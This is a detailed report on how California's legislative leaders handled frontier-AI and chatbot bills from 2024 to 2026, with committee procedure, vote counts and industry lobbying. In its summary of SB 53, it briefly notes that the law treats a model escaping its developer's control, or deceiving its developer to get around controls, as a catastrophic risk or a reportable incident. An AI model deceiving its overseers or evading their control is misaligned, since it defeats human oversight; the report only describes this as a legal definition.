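# California's Senate President pro Tempore and Assembly Speaker on frontier AI and chatbot bills, 2024–2026

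## The two offices and their power over a bill

The President pro Tempore of the Senate (the "pro Tem") and the Speaker of the Assembly lead the two chambers of the California State Legislature. The Senate has 40 members and the Assembly 80, and each chamber elects its leader by a majority of its full membership. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both, so the Democratic caucus (the party's members in that chamber) in effect chooses the leader, and the floor vote ratifies its choice. Both leaders appoint committee chairs and members, and a bill must pass several committees before it can become law.

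From 2024 to 2026, the Legislature considered several bills on artificial intelligence that technology companies lobbied hard to stop or change. SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Other bills concerned children's use of chatbots, and SB 813 (2026) concerned outside testing of AI. Bills that begin in the Senate are labeled SB, and those that begin in the Assembly are labeled AB. Robert Rivas led the Assembly in those years, and Mike McGuire and then Monique Limón led the Senate. All three are Democrats.

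### Terms of office

The Assembly elected Rivas Speaker on December 5, 2022, but the resolution kept the sitting Speaker, Anthony Rendon, in office until the following summer (California State Assembly, 2022). Rivas took the oath as 71st Speaker on June 30, 2023 (California State Assembly, *Assembly Daily Journal*, 2023), and again on December 2, 2024, when a new two-year session began.

McGuire became the 49th pro Tem on February 5, 2024, when the California State Senate passed *Senate Resolution No. 62* (2024), which the outgoing leader, Toni Atkins, had introduced.

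Accounts of when Limón took office differ because there were two public events, an oath in November 2025 and a ceremony in January 2026. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported in June 2025 that Senate Democrats had chosen Limón to succeed McGuire. Senators nominated her on September 11 and elected her by resolution two days later, 37 to 0. The resolution, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SR 66* (2025), set November 17, 2025 as the day she would take office. A California State Senate press release, *Senate President pro Tempore Monique Limón Has Taken the Oath of Office*, then announced that she had begun the role and would be formally sworn in on January 5, 2026. By the time of that ceremony, a colleague was already introducing McGuire as "Pro Tem Emeritus", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2026).

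The powers therefore passed from McGuire to Limón on November 17. The Legislature was in recess until January, so McGuire led the Senate through the rest of the 2024 session and all of the 2025 session, and Limón led it from the first vote of 2026.

### Referral and the Senate's policy committees

A new Senate bill goes first to the Senate Committee on Rules, which refers it to one or more committees for hearing. Under Rule 21.5(n) of the California State Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* (2025), no committee may set a bill for hearing until the Rules Committee has referred it. The pro Tem chairs the Rules Committee, but the decision formally belongs to the whole committee. Under section 9915 of the California Government Code, the two largest parties each fill two of the other seats, so the pro Tem and two fellow Democrats can outvote the two Republicans.

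Rule 12 lists the standing committees and the subjects that each should receive, but only as a guide, which does not bind the Rules Committee. For AI bills the guide settles very little. It has no entry for AI. Judiciary takes privacy and consumer protection, Energy, Utilities and Communications takes communications technology, and Governmental Organization takes disaster response. A bill about catastrophic risks from frontier models could plausibly go to any of these, or to two in succession, and every additional committee is another place where the bill can fail. (In 2026 Limón's Senate added a privacy committee to the choices.)

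Once a bill reaches a policy committee, the members vote on it at a hearing scheduled by the chair, who controls the calendar under Rule 21.5(h). The pro Tem sits on every committee without a vote, but has influence through Rule 11, which gives the pro Tem the power to appoint all committees other than Rules and name each chair and vice chair. In making these appointments, the pro Tem is to consider seniority, preference and experience, and to represent all parts of the state equally as far as practicable, which leaves a great deal of discretion.

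Chairs have some independence. They often have their own expertise, allies and ambitions, and a pro Tem who dislikes how a chair handles a bill cannot order a different vote. The formal remedy is to replace the chair, which is a severe response to a disagreement over one bill but is available mid-session. In December 2025, Limón reassigned committee seats for the remaining year of the 2025–26 session. The California State Senate's *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments* makes some of the changes effective immediately and the rest, including new committees, effective February 1, 2026.

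The Rules Committee also controls most exceptions to the ordinary timetable. A committee chair needs its approval to call a special meeting. Under Rule 21.2, senators may suspend a Senate or joint rule, for example to hear a bill after a deadline, only if the Rules Committee first finds that an extraordinary circumstance justifies it. So an author who is running out of time usually needs the pro Tem's help.

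### The suspense file

Bills that cost the state money go next to the Appropriations Committee. The Senate's committee places a bill on its suspense file if it would cost at least $50,000 from the state's General Fund or $150,000 from any source. The Assembly's committee uses the $150,000 threshold. A bill that gives an agency new duties will usually exceed these amounts.

Each committee then decides every bill on its file, often hundreds, at a single hearing shortly before the deadline for sending bills to the floor. The chair quickly reads out the outcomes. A bill passes, passes with amendments, or stays in the committee, which normally ends its chances for the year. Nobody testifies, and the committee takes no roll call on the bills it holds back and doesn't have to explain why it held them.

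Formally, the committee decides. But it settles the results before the hearing starts, and people in the Capitol widely assume that the leader's office helps decide the important ones. Outsiders can prove less about this stage than about any other. The leader appointed the committee's chair and majority, but a bill's death on the suspense file is not evidence that the leader asked for it. A real worry about cost, a hostile chair or a private request from the governor's staff would look the same from outside. A Senate bill faces this risk twice, because the Assembly's Appropriations Committee has its own suspense file.

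### The Senate floor

A bill that leaves committee goes onto the Daily File, the agenda for floor sessions. Most bills need 21 votes, a majority of all 40 senators, not just those present, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Rule 7 makes the pro Tem the presiding officer, with "particular responsibility" for the prompt disposition of bills.

McCormick (2026), in *With 30 Days Left, Monique Limón Decides What Moves*, described the practical effect more strongly, writing that hundreds of bills were still pending at the start of August and that Limón "will decide which of them reach a vote." This overstates her power under the rules, because bill authors normally choose whether to present their own bills, and committees had already removed many others. The claim is more accurate for the last weeks of a session, when floor time is short and authors depend on the pro Tem to negotiate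 with the Speaker and the governor, so an author whom the leader asks to wait has good reasons to agree.

### The Assembly and Rule 77.2

A bill that passes the Senate goes to the Assembly, where the Committee on Rules may refer it to a committee. Under Assembly Rule 45, a vote of 41 members can send it to a different one. The pro Tem chairs the Senate Rules Committee, while the Speaker exercises control by appointing the chair and members of the Assembly's, according to the rules in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Assembly committee can also delegate its powers to the Speaker by majority vote.

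The Speaker's other formal powers are broader than the pro Tem's in some respects. The Speaker decides the size, membership and chair of every standing committee, schedules committee meetings, and allocates funds, staff and office space. The staff and office space aren't tied to particular bills, but members know that the Speaker allocates them.

An Assembly committee must hear a bill if its author asks, according to a guide to the Assembly's rules in the California Globe, a news site on state politics. This protects authors from a chair who would rather do nothing, but the committee can still vote the bill down, and the Appropriations Committee can still place it on its suspense file. Members may also move on the floor to withdraw a bill from a committee under Rule 96, though a majority party seldom wants to overrule its own chairs in public.

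After the last committee, amendments can turn a bill into something that no committee has examined. Under Rule 77.2, if an amendment makes a substantial substantive change to the version that the last committee passed, the Speaker may refer the bill to the appropriate committee. The Speaker can do this without a vote, by letter to the Chief Clerk. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) prints one such letter from August 22, 2024, nine days before the end of that year's session. In it, Rivas re-referred SB 572, by Senator Henry Stern, to the Governmental Organization Committee and SB 1350, by Senator María Elena Durazo, to Labor and Employment. SB 572 had come off the inactive file that same day, where the Assembly keeps bills that are not moving.

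With so few days left, another committee hearing can kill a bill merely by taking time, but it can also be a formality. On September 12, 2025, Rivas used the rule to refer AB 915 and AB 1246, two Assembly bills that the Senate had amended and returned a day earlier. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) shows that the Assembly then waived the usual notice period so that both committees could hear them that afternoon or evening. A re-referral is therefore weaker evidence of what the Speaker wants than whether the leadership also finds time for the hearing. Because the rule uses the word "may," the Speaker can also spare a heavily amended bill another committee by leaving it on the floor.

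### The Assembly floor, and a deal that never got a vote

The Speaker sets what time the Assembly convenes and can change the order of business to speed up the work. When the minority objects, the majority can usually override it by a vote. On September 12, 2025, a Republican member refused consent to take up two budget-related bills out of order, and Democrats suspended the rule by a vote of 55 to 20.

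A bill's author, or the member who manages it in the second chamber, can easily take it off the agenda by asking for it to go to the inactive file. A motion to shelve a bill against their wishes is much harder to pass. Both happened on the same day in 2025. A Republican moved to shelve AB 1207, a bill to extend the state's carbon market, and lost 19 to 53, with Rivas voting no. SB 542, a measure on oil pipelines that the Los Angeles Times identifies as Limón's own, went onto the inactive file at the request of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly's majority leader. The Journal gives no reasons for such requests, so its one-line entry doesn't show whether an author set a bill aside willingly or under pressure.

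A Senate President pro Tem cannot bring a measure to a vote in the Assembly. A wildfire liability agreement, though unrelated to AI, illustrates this limit. The Assembly abandoned it on the last day of the session in August 2026, and it died without a vote. Limón said the Senate had the votes to pass it, but even if she had the 21 senators needed, it also required 41 votes in the Assembly.

Limón's count can't be checked because there was no roll call, and the outcome alone doesn't show why the Assembly dropped the bill. Rivas may have decided against the deal, or he may have found that too few Democrats would support it. A Speaker who knows a bill will lose has good reason to spare members the vote. The decision was final because California's constitution bars the Legislature from passing most bills after August 31 of an even-numbered year. It also requires a bill's final text to be in print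 for 72 hours before the vote, so a substitute written that evening could not have passed in time. Bills left over from the first year of a session can return in the second, but those left over from the second year, as in 2024 and 2026, have to start over.

### Concurrence, veto and override

If the Assembly amends a Senate bill, the bill returns to the Senate for concurrence, a vote on whether to accept the changes. An ordinary bill again needs 21 votes. Senate Rule 29.10, the counterpart of Assembly Rule 77.2, gives the pro Tem's side one more chance to intervene by allowing the Rules Committee to send the returned bill to a policy committee first. If the Senate refuses to concur, the two chambers can form a conference committee to work out a common text, though there is rarely time for this at the end of a session. The Speaker appoints the committee's three Assembly members, and the Senate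 Rules Committee appoints its three senators.

The governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill, and about a month for the large batch that arrives at the end of a session. A bill the governor neither signs nor vetoes in that time becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after both chambers passed it.

The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Democrats held enough seats throughout these years to do so without Republican votes. But overriding Newsom would have required the two leaders to lead their caucuses against a governor of their own party, and successful overrides have been almost unknown in California since about 1980. Bill authors and leaders treat a veto as final, so the governor's objections carry weight long before a bill reaches the governor's desk.

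## 2024: SB 1047 and the Google journalism agreement

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, two days after McGuire became pro Tem. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether their models could cause a catastrophe and to take reasonable care to prevent one. All three leaders voted for the bill, which passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it.

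### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which it defined by computing power and cost, and to some modified versions of them. Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, put the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and at least $100 million in training costs. The group said no public model was yet that large.

The Legislature's analyses, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), describe the bill's requirements for developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against intruders, write a safety plan and make sure the developer could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. The developer could not release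 the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026. They would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General, who could have sued over violations. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, with five members chosen by the governor and four by the Legislature. It would also have started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

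### Through the committees

The dates and votes below come from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | Referral to Senate Judiciary and Governmental Organization | none listed |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0 |
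| May 16 | Senate Appropriations | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate concurrence | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Veto | |

The Senate Rules Committee, which McGuire had just begun to chair, sent the bill to two policy committees, and no member of either voted against it. The bill then spent ten days on the Senate's suspense file and left it with amendments. McGuire and Limón voted for the bill on the floor on May 21. Shannon Grove, a Republican, cast the only no vote, and seven senators did not vote.

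In the Assembly, the bill went first to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The committee's analysis for its hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the risks of AI. The committee's staff later wrote an analysis for the full Assembly that openly supported the bill. They rejected several of the critics' complaints as misconceptions and called the bill's requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. This is evidence of the committee's view, but it doesn't show what Rivas did.

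The largest changes came on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file with amendments. These removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have overseen developers, and gave some of its work to the Attorney General. Developers would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments also restricted lawsuits brought before any harm occurred, although the Attorney General could still act on an imminent threat to public safety. One amendment made the bill stricter by moving the start of outside audits up from 2028 to 2026.

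Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state had a large budget deficit. Ari Kagan, whose company Momentum backed the bill, still wanted it to pass but told CalMatters that losing the new division had weakened it.

McGuire and Rivas could each easily have stopped SB 1047 without a public vote, on the suspense file in his own chamber, but the bill survived both times. This is fairly good evidence that neither leader was determined to kill it, but much weaker evidence that either worked for it, since a bill with this much support in committee could have passed under an indifferent leader.

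Rivas had another chance to send SB 1047 back to committee on August 22, when the Assembly amended it again on the floor. That day he used Rule 77.2 to send back two other Senate bills, but SB 1047 stayed on the floor. The staff analyses from before and after the amendment describe almost the same duties, so he may have had little reason to re-refer it.

### The Assembly vote and its conflicting counts

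The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the Journal of the California State Assembly. Rivas voted aye, and the Journal lists him as "Mr. Speaker". The "Rivas, L." among the noes is Luz Rivas, another member.

News reports and a press release gave several other vote counts. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* reported 41 to 9. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave 41 to 16 in the article and 41 to 9 in a photo caption. CalMatters reported 48 to 15. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 in its press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

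Most of the difference probably comes from when people counted. The presiding officer announced 41 to 9 when the roll closed, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024). Assembly members can add their votes later the same day if this doesn't change the result, and the Journal prints the final total. A housing bill by McGuire, taken up just before SB 1047, was 55 to 0 on the floor and 77 to 0 in the Journal. KQED's 41 to 16 appears to combine the announced ayes with the final noes.

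The 49 to 15 count is harder to explain. Its total of 64 votes matches the final count, so one member may have switched from aye to no. But the Journal lists vote changes for other bills that day and none for SB 1047, so Wiener's office may have miscounted.

A bill announced with 41 votes did not necessarily pass narrowly, because the presiding officer can close the roll once it has the 41 it needs. That day, a bill about restoring a former surname after divorce was announced at 41 to 0 on the floor and recorded as 77 to 0 in the Journal. But SB 1047 does seem to have taken longer than usual to reach 41. Steve Bennett, who presented it for Wiener, called it a close bill. Jim Wood, who was presiding, called for votes eight times before closing the roll, when three calls were usually enough. The record doesn't show whether Rivas was among the first 41 or added his vote after the bill had enough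 to pass.

Five members spoke in the debate, all in favor. Rivas did not speak, but his silence is not evidence of his private position on the bill. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no, and two Republicans voted yes. One of those Democrats, Jacqui Irwin, had voted for an earlier version in the privacy committee.

The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, though a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the count as 29 to 9. The bill history records only the total, so it doesn't show how McGuire and Limón voted on the final version.

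### Opposition and lobbying

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill. They argued that the cost of complying would hurt startups, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that developers could be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models. It also wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

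The bill's supporters, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that it applied to only a handful of very large developers, and that these companies had already promised the White House they would test their models.

OpenAI also wanted Congress, rather than the states, to regulate frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued this in a letter to Wiener on August 21, after the amendments. Wood told the Assembly that lobbyists had urged colleagues to wait for the federal government. Wood gave the example of surprise medical bills, on which Congress had acted five years after California.

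In July, Anthropic said it could not support SB 1047 without changes. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it.

The bill drew unusual opposition from within the Democratic Party. Eight House Democrats from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto it, warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". She denied that her opposition had anything to do with a possible contest between Wiener and her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, asked for more work on the bill.

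Much of this public pressure targeted Newsom, who would make the final decision. He had said in May that California should respond to calls for AI regulation but avoid overregulating. Rivas and McGuire therefore knew a veto was possible when their chambers voted, and a leader with private doubts could have let the bill pass and left the decision to him. The votes neither confirm this nor rule it out.

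Spending on lobbying the state government reached a record of about $540 million across all industries in 2024, up from $485 million in 2023. CalMatters (2025) linked the increase to third-quarter lobbying by Google, oil companies and utilities.

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September, its highest total there for any quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, a later CalMatters analysis reprinted in Piedmont Exedra, says that Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. The two figures probably count different things, since the full-year figure is smaller than the one for a single quarter. Neither separates spending on AI from spending on journalism. OpenAI, which lobbied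 in California for the first time that year, spent nearly $140,000.

These totals show how much the companies cared about the outcome, but not what lobbyists asked of Rivas or McGuire or whether either leader did anything in response.

### The veto and the missing override vote

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, about a month after the Legislature finished its regular work for the year. The bill had received 32 votes in the Senate in May and 30 in August, both above the 27 needed there to override a veto. It had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 needed.

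Supporters might have found those six votes among the 15 Assembly members who had not voted on the bill. Nine were Democrats, including two who were absent because of illness. If six of those Democrats and all 48 earlier supporters had voted for an override, it would have passed the Assembly without anyone switching from no to aye. But a vote to overrule a governor of one's own party is much harder to get than a vote for a bill, so an override would probably have started with fewer than 48 votes.

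The Legislature never held an override vote on SB 1047. The last entry in FastDemocracy's history of the bill is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". Overrides are rare, so the lack of a vote is weak evidence of how Rivas or McGuire felt about the bill.

### The Google journalism agreement

Google was also fighting two bills that would have made large technology companies pay for journalism. AB 886, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required platforms such as Google and Meta to pay news outlets a fee or negotiate a payment for using their content. It passed the Assembly in 2023, and Wicks then paused it while publishers argued over how to divide the money. SB 1327, by Senator Steve Glazer, would have charged large platforms a fee to fund a tax credit for outlets that employ local journalists. It needed a two-thirds majority, which was hard to get.

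Google responded by temporarily removing links to California news sites from some users' search results. It also said it might stop funding nonprofit newsrooms across the country. McGuire called these threats "an abuse of power".

In August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, the two sides announced an agreement that replaced both bills. According to The Markup's *California Tried To Make Google Pay News Outlets*, Google would pay $55 million over five years into a journalism fund at UC Berkeley and continue $10 million a year in existing grants. The state would add $70 million. Google would also pay $12.5 million a year toward an AI "accelerator", a program to help businesses, nonprofits and researchers experiment with AI. Former Assembly Speaker Bob Hertzberg, who helped negotiate the deal, said OpenAI would contribute technology services.

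These amounts come to $237.5 million over five years. *Google agreed to pay millions for California news*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the total at $250 million, with $110 million from Google for journalism, $70 million from the state and $70 million from Google for AI. In both versions, more than a quarter of the money goes to AI. Wicks's original bill had no AI provisions, and unions representing journalists feared that the program would help replace their members. Google opposed SB 1047 at the time, but neither report suggests the accelerator was part of a bargain over that bill.

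McGuire publicly objected that the agreement "lacks sufficient funding for newspapers and local media" and did not fully address inequities in the industry. Glazer called it "completely inadequate" compared with Canada, where Google pays about $73 million a year under a law similar to AB 886. Wicks, who had brokered the deal, told the AP that she saw no way forward for her bill and that the money was "better than zero".

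Wicks had some reason to think so, because Newsom had promised not to raise taxes that year, and some of the deal's supporters doubted he would sign a bill that opponents could describe as a tax on technology companies. Newsom praised the agreement, although his spokesperson said he had not taken part in it. The California News Publishers Association, which had sponsored AB 886, also supported the deal. CalMatters, which wrote the report that The Markup published, belongs to that association, and CalMatters' chief executive had urged other publishers to accept the deal.

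Neither report mentions any role for Rivas. Wicks chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, a post appointed by the Speaker. But authors can drop their own bills without the Speaker's permission, so her position is not evidence that he approved the deal.

McGuire objected, but as pro Tem he could not make Wicks continue with AB 886, even though the bill was in the Senate when she abandoned it. He still had some influence over the state's $70 million because the Legislature had to approve that money each year. The AP reported that concerns among other Democratic leaders could still disrupt the plan.

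## 2025: SB 53, two chatbot bills and the industry's campaign money

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new bill required developers of frontier models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but did not bar them from releasing a model the state considered too dangerous. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. That fall he also signed SB 243, the weaker of two bills on children's use of chatbots, and vetoed the stronger, AB 1064.

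### The governor's expert group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report on June 17, 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Wiener's office, says the report endorsed no particular bill but promoted a "trust, but verify" approach.

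The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), connects several parts of the bill to the report. The group recalled that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and argued that policymakers needed to see AI developers' own findings about risk. It favored incident reporting that was mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct, even if that conduct is legal.

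SB 53 did not follow all of the report's advice. The group had emphasized independent evaluation, but the final bill did not require outside audits. The group had also cautioned against choosing which developers to regulate by general company characteristics, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. SB 53 still put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and trade associations quoted the group's warning in arguing against the bill.

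That revenue test is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message, which criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, so its lighter duties probably did more to win his signature than any change in which models it covered.

### What SB 53 requires

A "large frontier developer" must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework covers how the company tests its models, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The law doesn't set a required level of safety for models, but a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes any voluntary promise in the framework enforceable.

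The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

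| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Prevent critical harm; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
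| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic information about each model, such as its intended uses.

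Senator Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

SB 53 revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in SB 1047. A 14-member consortium is to design it once the Legislature funds the work. The Speaker appoints three members from labor organizations and the Senate Rules Committee appoints another three, so both leaders have a small continuing role.

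### The bill changes after the Senate's 37–0 vote

The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Senate Governmental Organization | 13–0 |
| April 8 | Senate Judiciary | 13–0 |
| May 23 | Senate Appropriations | 6–0 |
| May 28 | Senate floor | 37–0 |
| July 1 | Assembly Judiciary | 12–0 |
| July 16 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 10–0 |
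| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–1 |
| September 5 | Amendments on the Assembly floor | |
| September 11 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, second hearing | 12–1 |
| September 12 | Assembly floor | 59–7 |
| September 13 | Senate concurrence | 29–8 |
| September 29 | Signature | |

The Senate Rules Committee, under McGuire, sent SB 53 to the same two policy committees as SB 1047. But the bill the Senate passed 37–0 in May was much smaller than the final law, consisting mainly of whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Wiener added the disclosure requirements in July, after the expert group had reported, so the full Senate first voted on them in September, when it concurred 29–8. The new requirements probably explain much of the drop in support.

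The May vote is therefore poor evidence of what McGuire or Limón thought about regulating frontier developers. Nobody voted no. LegiScan gives only totals for the concurrence vote, so it doesn't show how either senator voted.

Between the July committee hearing and September 5, Wiener accepted many changes that industry wanted. The amendments removed the independent audits that the bill would have required from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and took away the power of cities and counties to regulate frontier models. The Attorney General would no longer be able to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

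But Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly committee that the last amendments added transparency requirements for developers below the revenue threshold. He said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener gave a similar account at the hearing, and in the signing announcement he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

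This is good evidence that the governor's office helped shape the final bill. Rivas or McGuire may have taken part in the talks too, but neither Wiener nor Billen mentioned them.

### Who ordered the September hearing

The September 5 amendments came on the last day for changing bills on the floor. The Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, had obtained a waiver of an earlier internal deadline, which gave floor managers until 5 p.m. that day. The waiver applied to all bills, so it was not a special favor to SB 53.

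On September 8, Josh Lowenthal sent the amended SB 53 back to the Privacy Committee under Rule 77.2, according to the Journal of the California State Assembly. Lowenthal was the Assembly's Speaker pro Tempore, the member who usually presides over floor sessions in the Speaker's place. In the CalMatters transcript of the session, he says "I'm referring the following bills" and then lists SB 53 and two others.

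Rivas's name is not on the order. Rule 77.2 gives the power to the Speaker, so Lowenthal was presumably acting for Rivas, but the Journal doesn't show whether Rivas made the decision himself. Lowenthal sent back three more bills the same way on September 9 and 11. The order for SB 53 looks like ordinary end-of-session business, and the amendments were large enough to justify it.

The Assembly's leadership then made sure the committee had time to act. On September 9, Aguiar-Curry won unanimous consent to suspend the notice rule, Joint Rule 62(a), so that the committee could schedule SB 53 for September 11. That day, Lowenthal announced that the committee would meet during a break in the floor session. He was a member of the committee and voted for the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) records.

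The next day, Aguiar-Curry had another rule suspended so the Assembly could take up SB 53 out of its usual order. The bill passed late that evening. If Rivas had wanted to stop it, his lieutenants could have left it in committee until the session ended. Their help is stronger evidence of the leadership's support than anything in the record of SB 1047, though they helped many other bills that week.

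### The vote and the remaining objections

Rivas voted for SB 53, according to the Journal of the California State Assembly. Seven members voted no, all of them Republicans, and four other Republicans voted yes. Jacqui Irwin, one of the Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, voted for SB 53 in committee and on the floor.

But a Speaker's vote does not decide the outcome. Later that night Rivas voted for SB 295, a bill on pricing algorithms, and it failed 13 to 24.

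The large AI companies were less united against SB 53 than against SB 1047. Anthropic supported it. The company wrote that disclosure was better than the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and would keep companies from cutting back their safety programs to compete. At the hearing, the committee's Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them.

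Two of their trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. These three objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that the law already protected whistleblowers, and that frequent reports to the state could expose sensitive information to hackers.

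Their complaint that SB 53 overlooked dangerous models from small companies was harder to answer. Wiener told Dixon that he did not want to burden startups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that training models of this size was so expensive that few companies could do it. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on training staying expensive. The committee's staff noted that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

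*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the announcement from the governor's office, quotes Newsom, Wiener and the leaders of the expert group but does not mention Rivas or McGuire. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, since such announcements usually feature the governor and the bill's author.

### SB 243 and AB 1064

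The two chatbot bills came after parents had accused chatbot companies of contributing to their children's suicides. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to respond.

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

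Padilla's bill became weaker on its way through the Legislature. An early version would have barred operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after late amendments. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025.

AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further than SB 243, which mostly requires companies to take specified precautions. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, or of having sexually explicit conversations with them.

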